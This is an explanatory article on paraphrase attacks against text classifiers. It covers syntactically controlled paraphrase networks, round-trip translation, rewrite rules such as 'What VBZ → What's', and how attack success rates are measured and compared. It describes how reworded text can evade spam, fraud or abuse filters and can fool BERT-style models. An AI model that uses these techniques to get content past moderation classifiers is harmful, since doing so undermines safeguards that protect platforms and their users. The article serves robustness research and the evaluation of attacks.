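# Paraphrase attacks on text classifiers: controlled syntax, round-trip translation and language-model rewriting

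## What is a paraphrase attack, and what counts as success?

A paraphrase attack tries to make a text classifier mislabel a text by rewording it. A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score ("positive, 93%"). The attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and rewrites all of it so that a human reader would still choose the same label. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes.

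Companies and platforms use classifiers to filter spam, detect fraud and catch abusive posts, so some people have an obvious motive to reword their text to evade them. Researchers also use paraphrase attacks to test what a model has learned. If a model recognises a positive review but misclassifies the same opinion in a different sentence structure, it may have learned patterns in its training sentences rather than what makes a review positive.

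Most experiments draw on a few tasks and public datasets. In sentiment analysis, the classifier decides whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. The usual dataset is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews with human ratings. SST-2 is its two-label version. In hate speech detection, the labels are "hateful" and "clean". AG's News contains news items in four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Textual entailment means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and SICK is a dataset of mostly short, simple sentence pairs for this task. GLUE is a benchmark that combines several English-understanding tasks, including SST-2 and three entailment datasets.

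### One sentence, three rewrites

An adversarial example is an altered input that a classifier gets wrong, even though it got the original right and the correct label has not changed. In the notation of *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the victim model $F$ (the classifier under attack) gives a text $x$ its correct label, $F(x) = y$, and the attacker looks for an $x'$ whose correct label is still $y$ but for which $F(x') \neq y$.

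Attacks differ in how much of the text they change. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) lists many rewrites of one line about the film *Safe Conduct*: "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". Three of the rewrites change the line to three different extents. Whether a rewrite flips the prediction depends on the victim model.

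| Level | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Character | safe Conduct, however Ambitious And well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye | Three capital letters |
| Word | safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to strike the entertainment bull's-eye | "strike" for "hit" |
| Sentence | safe conduct might be ambitious and well-intentioned, but it misses the entertainment bull's-eye | The structure of the whole sentence |

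A paraphrase attack may rewrite the whole sentence, whereas a word-level attack only swaps single words, usually for near-synonyms. Papers often call paraphrase attacks "sentence-level attacks", but that term is broader. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also uses it for attacks that add a random web address to the input without paraphrasing anything.

Whether an attack changes single words or whole sentences affects how the attacker searches. If ten words in a sentence each have five possible substitutes, there are about 60 million variants, and the attacker can search them one swap at a time, keeping each one that lowers the classifier's confidence. A paraphraser usually produces finished sentences, which the attacker accepts or rejects whole. There are far fewer of these to try, as Wang and colleagues point out, but they tend to be better English.

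### Why text has no invisible change

Researchers first described adversarial examples for image classifiers. The attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts, and the altered picture looks identical to the original to a person, so the correct label clearly stays the same.

Text offers no such guarantee. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that any two different strings of characters can be told apart, and even a single changed letter is visible. Researchers usually set conditions on the rewrite instead. In a recent version, from *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), the rewrite should preserve meaning and grammar and arouse no suspicion in a human reader. Whether it meets each condition is a judgement about language,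 which a program can only approximate.

Morris and colleagues sort the conditions into four groups and illustrate a violation of each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical. A version full of digits and stray symbols exceeds the limit on how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar, but a reader would suspect tampering.

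Paraphrase attacks don't limit how many characters can change, since a good paraphrase can share few words with its source. Whether a reader suspects that a text has been altered depends on the setting. A sentence that would pass in a small child's homework looks odd in an academic paper, and people who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered the file and don't care.

### Same meaning, same label, natural wording

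Papers tend to conflate three conditions, though each can hold without the others: the correct label stays the same, the meaning is preserved, and the wording is natural. The definition of an adversarial example requires only the first. Attackers usually meet it by preserving the meaning, and only some of them also need natural wording.

A paraphrase can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) give a review sentence that praises characters as "often very creatively constructed from figure to backstory", which their system paraphrases as "often built from memory to backstory". The paraphrase drops the creativity, and "from memory" makes almost no sense, but readers would still call the sentence positive because it opens by calling the characters interesting.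 Topic labels allow even larger changes in meaning, since a report that a team won and a report that it lost are both sports news.

Conversely, a small change of meaning can change the correct label. One dataset that Roth and colleagues attack sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Their attack turns "Where does one find Rider College?", which calls for a location, into "How does one find Rider College?", and they list this as a success. But "how" arguably calls for directions, so the classifier had some reason to drop the label "location". Its new answer, "abbreviation", is wrong on any reading, so the example does expose a mistake, but it isn't clear that the paraphrase preserved the label. In the *Safe Conduct* line, deleting "fails to" makes the film hit the bull's-eye and turns a negative review positive with nearly every word in place, so a classifier that then answers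 "positive" is correct.

A paraphrase can preserve a passage's meaning and still change its correct label. Suppose the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore", the example Morris and colleagues use, keeps the meaning but may well change the correct label. This can happen in any task whose labels concern style, but not in the four common tasks.

Natural wording is independent of the other two criteria. The sentence about finding Rider College is fluent, whereas the *Safe Conduct* line with "and and and and" added at the end keeps its meaning but looks like a software error. Wang and colleagues kept examples with typos and broken grammar in their benchmark as long as annotators agreed on the label. That is a sensible choice for testing whether the classifier made a mistake, but a poor one for studying an attacker who must also get past a human moderator.

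Researchers ask human judges different questions because the conditions differ. Iyyer and colleagues showed people the paraphrase and asked them to pick a label. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Pfründer and colleagues attacked a classifier that separates true stories from invented ones. Judges can't determine that label from the text alone, so the researchers asked whether the rewrite followed realistically from a short summary of the original. A rewrite could do well on one question and badly on another.

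### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds at least one rewrite that changes the prediction. If the attacker tries rewrites $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$ of each text $x$, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : F(x) = y \text{ and } F(x'_k) \neq y \text{ for some } k \le K\}}{\#\{(x,y) : F(x) = y\}}$$

The denominator leaves out texts that the victim model already misclassified, since they have no correct prediction to overturn. $K$ is the candidate budget, the number of rewrites per input that the attacker may try on the victim model.

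The formula does not measure whether the original label is still correct after paraphrasing. Validity measures this as the share of successful adversarial examples to which human judges still give the original label. Multiplying attack success rate by validity gives the valid success rate, a rough estimate of how often the attack really works.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 450 of those. The attack success rate is 50%. Some papers instead report accuracy under attack, which is 45% because the classifier still labels 450 of the 1,000 reviews correctly. If judges give the original label to 60% of the flipped reviews, the valid success rate is 30%, or 270 of the 900. The other 180 flips are excluded because the judges no longer gave those reviews the original label.

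The estimate is rough for three reasons. Judges see only a sample, 100 examples per system in Iyyer and colleagues and 200 per attack in Qi and colleagues, and with 100 examples a measured validity of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points. Many attacks also stop at the first rewrite that flips the prediction. If that rewrite is invalid, the attacker might have found a valid one by continuing, and the product does not account for this. Finally, successful examples are not representative of an attack's rewrites, because a search for flipped predictions also tends to select rewrites whose true label changed.

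Wang and colleagues report a "curated" success rate, which is similar to the valid success rate but stricter. It counts only the examples left after filtering, which includes a check of each example by five annotators. The filters also discard any example that fails to fool two further models and any word-level example that changes more than 15% of the words, so a low curated rate does not by itself mean that people disagreed with the labels.

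### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can calculate which change would most increase its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the predicted label, sometimes with its confidence. Most paraphrase attacks are black-box, which is also the more realistic case for someone attacking a company's filter from outside.

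An attacker who sees the classifier's confidence as well as its label can tell which failed rewrites came closest to succeeding. If one rewrite lowers the confidence from 95% to 60% and another leaves it unchanged, the attacker can build on the first, whereas someone who sees only labels can't tell the two apart. Roth and colleagues note that definitions differ on whether an attack that needs confidences is black-box or "grey-box", and that most of the ready-made models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, report confidences anyway.

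### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

The largest pitfall in comparing success rates is the candidate budget, the number of rewrites tried per input. If each rewrite flips the prediction with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ rewrites flips it is $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 5%, ten tries succeed on about 40% of inputs and fifty tries on about 92%, even with the same paraphraser and victim model. Published budgets range from 10 rewrites per input in Iyyer and colleagues to 50 in Qi and colleagues.

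Real rewrites are not independent, and some inputs are much easier to flip than others. Suppose one input in ten flips half the time and the rest never flip. The average is still 5% per try, but ten tries succeed on about 10% of inputs, and so do fifty. If the tries on each input remain independent, such differences between inputs can only lower the success rate below the simple formula's 40% and 92%. We therefore can't safely convert a success rate at one budget into a rate at another without the results of the individual tries.

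Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with a harmful request. One published comparison scored the winning method on the best of 392 responses and its rival on a single response. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

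Papers also differ in the checks a rewrite must pass to count as a success. Morris and colleagues took a well-known word-level attack, kept its search procedure, and tightened its automatic checks on similarity and grammar until human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. Its success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. They also compared it with an older attack that had reported a lower success rate. Under identical checks, the older attack's search did slightly better, so the newer attack's published lead came from its laxer checks.

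The success rate also depends on which inputs are attacked. Pfründer and colleagues attacked only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, because a ten-point drop flips a two-way prediction made at 55%, while a thirty-point drop doesn't flip one made at 90%. An attack on all correctly classified inputs includes the easy ones near the boundary, so it should have a higher success rate even if the method is no better.

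## How does a network told which syntax to use produce adversarial sentences?

Most automatic paraphrasers swap a few words and leave the sentence structure alone. Iyyer and colleagues wanted paraphrases that rearrange the sentence, so they trained a syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), which takes a sentence and a description of the grammatical structure its paraphrase should have. An attacker can give it one sentence with ten different target structures and submit all ten paraphrases to the victim model.

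A pair of sentences in Iyyer's slides for a University of Massachusetts course shows why changing a sentence's syntax might fool a classifier. "Doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this American drama" and "American drama doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this" use the same words and both praise the film, yet a sentiment classifier labelled one positive and the other negative. The pair is older than SCPN, which produces such rewrites automatically.

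### Writing a sentence's structure as a string

A parse tree shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases and how the phrases make up the sentence. In "She drove home.", "She" is a noun phrase and "drove home" is a verb phrase. The verb phrase contains a past-tense verb and, in this analysis, another noun phrase, "home". Iyyer and colleagues remove the words and write the tree as nested brackets:

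`(S (NP (PRP)) (VP (VBD) (NP (NN))) (.))`

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PRP for pronoun, VP for verb phrase, VBD for past-tense verb and NN for singular noun.

A syntactic template is the top two levels of a sentence's parse tree, which are the root and the nodes directly beneath it. Iyyer and colleagues write the template of "She drove home." as S → NP VP, omitting the full stop, which later papers tend to keep. "The committee that met on Tuesday rejected the plan." has the same template because the two trees differ only at lower levels.

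A complete parse would specify the paraphrase's syntax more precisely than a template, but no one has that parse before the paraphrase is written. A template is short enough to pick from a list instead.

### Training pairs from Czech subtitles

The network needs many examples of sentences rewritten with a different structure. These came from ParaNMT-50M, a corpus that Wieting and Gimpel (2017) built from CzEng, a collection of texts in both Czech and English, many of them film subtitles. They machine-translated the Czech sentences into English and paired each translation with CzEng's English version. The two should mean the same thing because they correspond to the same Czech sentence. The translation took over 10,000 hours of GPU time and produced more than 51 million pairs.

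Czech has no special role here, since earlier experiments had found little difference between Czech, German and French, and much larger differences between kinds of text. Wieting and Gimpel preferred CzEng to three other Czech-English collections because its sentences are short, which helps the translation system, and because their structures vary more. They measured that variety using only the top two levels of each parse tree, the levels that make up a template.

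Some of the pairs differ in structure as well as wording. One pair matches "it was good in spite of the taste" with "despite the flavor, it felt good", where the phrase about the taste has moved to the front. The translation system made this change without being instructed to, and the corpus has 51 million pairs, so such changes occur often enough for a network to learn from them.

The corpus is noisy. Two experts rated 500 pairs, 100 from each of five bands of automatic similarity score, and Wieting and Gimpel estimate from the ratings that about 30 million pairs are strong paraphrases. If we weight the same ratings by band size, roughly one pair in six is not a paraphrase. Any network trained on the corpus presumably picks up some of that noise.

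Iyyer and colleagues then ran an automatic parser over both sentences in every pair, so they had the structure of each original and its paraphrase without labeling any transformations by hand.

### From a template to a finished sentence

SCPN uses two LSTMs, one after the other. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward.

The parse generator takes the original sentence's parse and the target template, and expands the template into a full parse. It needs the original's parse because the lower levels of the new parse depend on how much material the sentence contains. In training, it is given the first sentence's parse and the top two levels of the second sentence's parse from each pair, and learns to predict the rest of the second parse.

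The paraphraser then writes the sentence. An encoder reads the original, and a decoder produces the paraphrase one piece of a word at a time. An ordinary decoder works from the piece it has just written and a summary of the original sentence. Iyyer and colleagues add a summary of the target parse:

$$h_t = \text{LSTM}([w_{t-1};\, a_t;\, z_t])$$

Here $h_t$ is the decoder's state at step $t$, $w_{t-1}$ represents the previous piece of text, $a_t$ is a weighted average over the encoded original sentence and $z_t$ is a weighted average over the encoded target parse. The decoder uses attention, recomputing both sets of weights at every step. For example, it can put most of its weight on the part of the parse that describes an opening prepositional phrase while it writes that phrase. A fixed summary of the parse would work less well because a bracketed parse can run to hundreds of symbols.

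During training, the decoder receives the true parse of the second sentence and learns to reproduce that sentence. An attack has no second sentence, so the decoder uses the parse generator's output instead. Given the review line "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and a template that opens with a prepositional phrase, SCPN produces "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

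### Which templates, and which rewrites to throw away

Iyyer and colleagues limited the choice to the twenty most common templates in the corpus. The system does not check whether a template suits a given sentence.

OpenAttack, a public toolkit of text attacks, includes an SCPN attack with ten hand-picked templates. The list below gives each template with an example of how it would rewrite "She drove home." The examples are made up, not output from the network.

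| Template | Structure | "She drove home." forced into it |
|---|---|---|
| `(S (NP) (VP) (.))` | Subject and predicate | She drove home. |
| `(S (VP) (.))` | Verb phrase alone | Drove home. |
| `(NP (NP) (.))` | Noun phrase alone | Her drive home. |
| `(FRAG (SBAR) (.))` | Subordinate clause alone | Because she drove home. |
| `(S (S) (,) (CC) (S) (.))` | Two joined clauses | She left, and she drove home. |
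| `(S (LST) (VP) (.))` | List marker and verb phrase | 1. Drove home. |
| `(SBARQ (WHADVP) (SQ) (.))` | Question with "how", "why" or "when" | When did she drive home? |
| `(S (PP) (,) (NP) (VP) (.))` | Opening prepositional phrase | In her car, she drove home. |
| `(S (ADVP) (NP) (VP) (.))` | Opening adverb | Then she drove home. |
| `(S (SBAR) (,) (NP) (VP) (.))` | Opening subordinate clause | When it ended, she drove home. |

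A short sentence fits only the syntactic template it already has, and rewriting it to match any other adds or loses something. Longer sentences have more phrases to move around, so they fit more of the templates.

To remove the worst results, Iyyer and colleagues keep only rewrites that pass two automatic checks. The first requires an n-gram overlap with the original, a measure of how many short word sequences the two share, of at least 0.5. The second requires a similarity score of at least 0.7, calculated by comparing vectors that a model produces for the two sentences. The overlap check favours rewrites that move phrases without changing them, which is the method's purpose, but it also excludes good paraphrases that use new words.

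The toolkit's version applies neither check. It generates ten rewrites, submits them all to the victim model and returns one that changes the label, if any does. Results obtained with it therefore come from a looser attack than the published one.

### Does the output keep the meaning and obey the template?

Crowd workers rated each output as not a paraphrase, an ungrammatical paraphrase, or a grammatical paraphrase. They judged 22% of sentences not to be paraphrases when the network worked from full parses, and 18% when it worked from templates. The rate for uncontrolled round-trip translation was also about 18%, so specifying a structure caused little additional loss of meaning on this test.

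The network often failed to produce the requested syntax. Iyyer and colleagues parsed the output and counted how often the top two levels of the parse exactly matched the requested template. The match rate was 64.5% with "gold" parses, taken from real paraphrases, and 51.6% with parses from the parse generator.

*Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) gives a rough idea of how often a system would match the target template by accident. On a test sample from the same corpus, returning the original sentence unchanged matched the template 33.6% of the time, since many sentences and their paraphrases share a structure. Round-trip translation through German matched 29.0% of the time, slightly less often than the unchanged sentences. SCPN's 51.6% is clearly better than both but far from full control.

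Huang and Chang also ran the published SCPN with gold parses and measured a match rate of 83.9%, far above the original 64.5%. Some of their test sentences may have been in SCPN's training data, since both come from the same corpus. On three other datasets they got between 72% and 87%, so the match rate evidently depends a good deal on the sentences.

An attacker doesn't need every rewrite to match its template. The templates are there to produce varied rewrites, and one with the wrong structure can still change the classifier's prediction.

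### The attack on two classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked LSTM classifiers on SST, whose review sentences are often long and complicated, and on SICK. For each held-out example, they drew ten of their twenty templates at random and generated a rewrite from each. As a baseline, they took the ten most probable outputs of uncontrolled round-trip translation, so both attacks had the same number of candidates. An example counted as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one rewrite wrong. Crowd workers labelled 100 adversarial examples per system.

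The last column is the valid success rate.

| Dataset | Attack | Broken | Validity | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32.2% |
| SST | Round-trip translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 13.8% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26.3% |
| SICK | Round-trip translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 16.5% |

SCPN does better on both datasets, by a factor of more than two on SST and about 1.6 on SICK. Nearly all of the lead comes from the larger share of examples it breaks. With samples of 100, the validity figures are too close to show that either system keeps labels more reliably. Even the nine-point gap on SST has a margin of error of about twelve points. The smaller lead on SICK makes sense, because short, plain sentences leave little to rearrange.

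The valid success rates do not account for the chance that a review with one invalid flip also has a valid one. If a review has two flipped rewrites and each independently keeps its label with probability 0.77, the chance that at least one is valid is $1 - 0.23^2$, or about 95%. If every broken SST review had two such flips, SCPN's valid success rate on SST would be nearly 40% instead of 32%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because two rewrites of an ambiguous review are likely to both lose the label more often than independence implies. Correcting for this would require the number of flips per example.

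The published percentages may also understate attack success. They are shares of the held-out examples, and the SST classifier was right on only about 83% of test sentences. If the held-out total includes reviews it had already misclassified, the attack success rate on the others would be nearer 50%. The comparison between the two attacks is valid either way, since both were tested on the same classifier and examples.

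A more serious concern is that the comparison may be unfair to the baseline. A translation system's ten most probable outputs are usually near-copies of one another, so if one fails to fool the classifier, the other nine probably fail too. SCPN's ten rewrites differ by design, so part of its lead may come from variety in general rather than syntax in particular. A baseline that forced the translations to vary would show how much of the effect is due to syntax.

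### Moving clauses and swapping words

The successful examples from the two attacks look different. Round-trip translation turned a line about an actor using "his frailty" to suggest a life of "ruthlessness" into one about "his weakness" and "recklessness". The sentence kept its structure, and near-synonyms caused the classifier's error, as they might in a word-level attack. The syntax-controlled rewrite about the suffering child uses almost the same words as the original in a new order.

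The training data suggests why translation behaves this way. In *ParaAMR*, Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers 300 pairs from Wieting and Gimpel's corpus. The workers judged 38.3% almost identical, 45.0% different only in some words, and 16.7% very different in structure or wording. A translation system that outputs its most probable sentence will mostly produce paraphrases of the first two kinds. But a sixth of the corpus's 51 million pairs is still more than eight million, and Iyyer and colleagues could produce the rarer kind on demand by making the template an input.

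Wieting and Gimpel saw a related effect when they used the same corpus to train a paraphraser with no control over syntax. It tended to correct the grammar and standardise the input. This is of little use to an attacker, because a classifier has usually seen plenty of ordinary sentences.

### When the template does not fit

SCPN's worst output comes from templates that can't fit the sentence's content. Iyyer and colleagues give the example "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes". With a template that opens with a subordinate clause, the network produces a decent paraphrase, "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". With a less suitable template, it produces "look at the time the thief comes".

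The network can also drop content from the input. Sun, Ma and Peng (2021), in *AESOP*, gave SCPN the sentence "i had a dream yesterday and it was about you" with the template for an opening adverb, a subject and a predicate. That template has no slot for a second clause, and SCPN produced "maybe it was about you", which matches the template exactly but leaves out the dream. In another of their examples, a question about the best way to get Manchester United tickets became "what's the best way to get manchester?"

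Sometimes the template itself changes the meaning, however well the network fills it. Given a declarative template, Huang and Chang's own generator, SynPG, turns the request "can you adjust the cameras?" into the statement "you can adjust the cameras". This may not matter for sentiment, but it could easily change an entailment label.

To measure how common bad paraphrases are, Sun and colleagues ran ten fixed templates on 50 sentences from each of two datasets. They asked annotators whether each result was natural, fluent and faithful to the original, and counted it only if two annotators agreed. SCPN's paraphrases passed 33.0% of the time on questions from the website Quora and 17.4% of the time on sentences from Wieting and Gimpel's corpus, far below the roughly 80% that Iyyer and colleagues' workers accepted as paraphrases. The stricter question must account for some of the gap, since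 it rules out faulty grammar. Much of the rest probably comes from judging the output of all ten templates for every sentence, whether or not the template suited it.

The same experiment separates two causes of failure, a weaker language model and unsuitable templates. AESOP, a generator built on the pretrained language model BART, normally picks its own templates. It finds training sentences structured like the input, looks up the structures of their paraphrases, and samples from those. When Sun and colleagues gave AESOP the same ten fixed templates as SCPN, 58.0% of its outputs passed on the questions and 49.0% on the other sentences. When AESOP chose its own templates, 65.0% and 70.6% passed. So a better language model helped a great deal by itself, and suitable templates added a little for the questions and much more for the other sentences.

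AESOP followed the fixed templates less closely than SCPN did. Given the dream sentence and the same unsuitable template, it departed from the template and wrote "you were in my dream last night". Departing from a bad template makes a generator more useful to an attacker who needs valid rewrites.

### Later generators, and the one tested as an attack

Several groups tried to improve on SCPN's training data or its method of control. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, called templates inflexible because they cover only the top of the parse tree. Their system proposes new orders for the phrases in each input sentence, then guides the paraphraser to follow one of them, which avoids asking for a structure the sentence can't fill.

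Huang and Chang's SynPG trains without paraphrase pairs. It receives the words of a sentence without their order, plus the sentence's parse, and learns to reconstruct the sentence. To paraphrase, the user keeps the words and changes the parse. Human raters judged 23.7% of its outputs not to be paraphrases, against 14.0% for round-trip translation. Huang and Chang attacked classifiers with SCPN, not SynPG. Adding SynPG's paraphrases to the classifiers' training data reduced the share of examples that SCPN broke.

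Other work used abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who did what to whom as a graph and leaves out word order. In *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations*, Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2022) trained a generator this way and, like Huang and Chang, used it to enlarge training data. ParaAMR, a dataset released a year later, contains about 15 million source sentences, with an average of almost seven paraphrases each. To make a paraphrase, a program converts a sentence to a graph, picks a different concept as the graph's starting point, and turns the graph back into text, which tends to begin with the new concept.

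ParaAMR's paraphrases differ from their sources by an average of 22.1 parse-tree edits, measured automatically, compared with 13.9 for Wieting and Gimpel's corpus. Human raters saw a much smaller improvement, rating 18.2% of ParaAMR's paraphrases "very different", compared with 16.7% of Wieting and Gimpel's. Huang and colleagues tested the dataset in three applications, none of them an attack. In one, they retrained an SCPN-style generator, and its output became slightly closer to human-written paraphrases.

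*Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) compared ChatGPT, prompted with five examples, with AESOP, a specialised system whose underlying model has only 140 million parameters. AESOP did better on every measure of meaning and structure. ChatGPT's results were better when the prompt contained a sentence to imitate than when it contained a parse. Today's models are far stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023.

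AESOP is the only one of these later generators that its developers tested as an attack. Sun and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on SST-2 and on RTE, a small entailment dataset in GLUE. They generated ten paraphrases of each development example, rewriting only the second sentence of each RTE pair, and kept the best five. They collected every paraphrase that BERT got wrong after getting the original right, which gave 404 from SST-2's 872 reviews and 341 from RTE's 277 pairs.

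They do not report an attack success rate, but the counts put limits on it. BERT was right on 91.9% of the SST-2 reviews, about 801, which makes roughly 4,000 paraphrases at five per review. Of these, 10% flipped the prediction. The flips would cover 10% of those reviews if they came five to a review, and 50% if no review had more than one. On RTE, BERT was right on only 62.8% of the pairs, about 174, and 39% of the paraphrases flipped its prediction, so at least 39% of those pairs must have had a successful attack.

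The validity of the examples has to be inferred from the same data. Sun and colleagues collected only examples that BERT got wrong, so it would have scored zero against the original labels. Three crowd workers then relabelled each example, and against the new labels BERT scored 18.6% on SST-2 and 46.9% on RTE. The workers had rejected the original label of every example that BERT now got right.

On SST-2 that puts validity at 81% at most, since the workers could also answer "undecided". On RTE, which has only two labels, it comes to about 53%, so in nearly half of the apparent successes the paraphrase had changed the correct answer and BERT's new prediction was right. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single detail, which can easily be lost in a paraphrase loose enough to still preserve a review's sentiment.

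## How does round-trip translation reveal rewording rules that break a model?

Each adversarial sentence from SCPN breaks the victim model on a single input, so a developer who wants to fix the model has to read through them and guess what they have in common. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) automates much of this work. It uses round-trip translation to find single rewrites that break a model, then turns them into search-and-replace rules, such as "What is" → "What's", that apply to any sentence containing the words.

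They call a single rewrite of this kind a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) and a rule a semantically equivalent adversarial rule (SEAR). The method is black-box, and they tested it on three models. One classifies sentiment, one does reading comprehension by picking out the phrase in a paragraph that answers a question, and one does visual question answering by choosing one of four answers to a question about a picture.

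### Scoring a paraphrase by translating it

An SEA must change the model's prediction without changing the text's meaning. Running the model shows whether the prediction changed. To check the meaning, Ribeiro and his co-authors used a paraphrase model from Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata's *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation* (2017).

That model translates an English sentence into several foreign sentences and then translates all of them back at once. For each word of the new English sentence, the model computes a separate set of probabilities from each foreign sentence. It averages these within each language, giving more weight to the more probable translations, and then averages across languages. A single translation can lose part of the meaning, but several are less likely to all lose the same part. Ribeiro and colleagues used Portuguese and French, so "Good movie!"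 becomes "Bom filme!" and "Bon film!" and might come back as "Good film!"

The result is a probability $P(x' \mid x)$ for every possible paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$. These probabilities can't be compared between sentences, because the paraphrases of each sentence have to share a total of 1. If a sentence has many good paraphrases, each gets a small share. The score therefore divides by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

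$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

The slides for the conference talk by Ribeiro and colleagues work through two cases.

| Original | What comes back | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good movie | Good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| Good movie | Good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Good movie | Great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
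| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Replacing "good" with "great" is the same edit in both cases. The raw probability is twice as high for the single word, but the scores are equal.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if its score is at least 0.0008. To set this threshold, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers whether rewrites kept the meaning, then chose the cut-off that best separated those judged equivalent from the rest. A paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than a copy and still pass, but a few changed words can use up that margin, because a sentence's probability is a product over its words and every change lowers it. If each changed word is 30 times less probable than the original word, two changes give a score of about 0.0011, which passes, and three give about 0.00004, which fails. The score therefore favours small edits, regardless of their effect on the meaning.

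To find an SEA, the program submits paraphrases to the victim model in descending order of score until the prediction changes or the score drops below the threshold. The number of paraphrases tried therefore varies by input. In one example, the visual model answers "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" to four of its paraphrases. Of these, "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?" are equivalent to the original, "What color is it?" is close enough to be useful, and "How color is tray?" is ungrammatical.

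### From one sentence to a rule

In one reading-comprehension example, a paragraph describes teachers whose cases caused "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answers with that phrase. When asked "What's been the result of this publicity?", it wrongly answers "teacher misconduct".

The program first finds the smallest stretch of text that turns one question into the other, here "What has" → "What's". It also proposes versions that include a neighbouring word, such as "What has been" → "What's been", which are safer but apply to fewer questions. To cover more questions, it proposes versions that replace words with their parts of speech, such as "What VBZ" → "What's" and "WP VBZ" → "WP's". VBZ stands for a third-person singular present-tense verb, such as "is" or "has", and WP for a pronoun like "what" or "who",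 so the last rule also turns "Who is" into "Who's".

Broader rules produce more bad rewrites. For example, the rule "What VBZ" → "What's" would turn "What causes rain?" into "What's rain?" The program therefore applies each candidate rule to the whole dataset and keeps it only if at least 90% of the rewritten sentences pass the score threshold. The rule "What" → "Which" fails this test because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?"

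Thousands of rules may survive, and a person will read only a few. The program looks for a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules that maximises

$$\sum_{x \in X} \max_{r \in R} S(x, r(x)) \cdot \text{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

Here $r(x)$ is the sentence $x$ after rule $r$ changes it, $X$ is the set of sentences, and $\text{SEA}(x, r(x))$ is 1 if the rewrite is an SEA and 0 otherwise. Each sentence counts once, through the best rule that breaks it, so a second rule that breaks the same sentences adds little.

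Finding the best set of rules is computationally infeasible, so the program is greedy and adds whichever rule raises the total most at each step. Suppose rule A breaks questions 1 to 5, rule B breaks questions 1 to 4 and rule C breaks questions 6 and 7, all with equal scores. With room for two rules, the program picks A and then C, even though B breaks more questions than C, because A already breaks all of B's questions. For sums of this kind, the greedy choice always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

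A person then reads the selected rules with examples of their effects and rejects any that change the meaning. In the reading-comprehension experiment, the rule "What VBZ" → "What's" turned 2% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

### Which rules broke the models

The last column below gives each rule's flip rate. This is an attack success rate with a candidate budget of one, because a rule produces a single rewrite per input.

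| Task | Rule | Example after the rule | Prediction | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Reading | What VBZ → What's | What's the NASUWT? | Trade unions → Teachers in Wales | 2% |
| Visual | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which color is the jet? | Gray → White | 3.9% |
| Visual | WP VBZ → WP's | Who's holding the baby? | Woman → Man | 3.3% |
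| Visual | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | Pink → Green | 2.2% |
| Visual | ADV is → ADV's | Where's the jet? | Sky → Airport | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | is → was | Ray Charles was legendary. | Positive → Negative | 4% |
| Sentiment | movie → film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | Negative → Positive | 2% |

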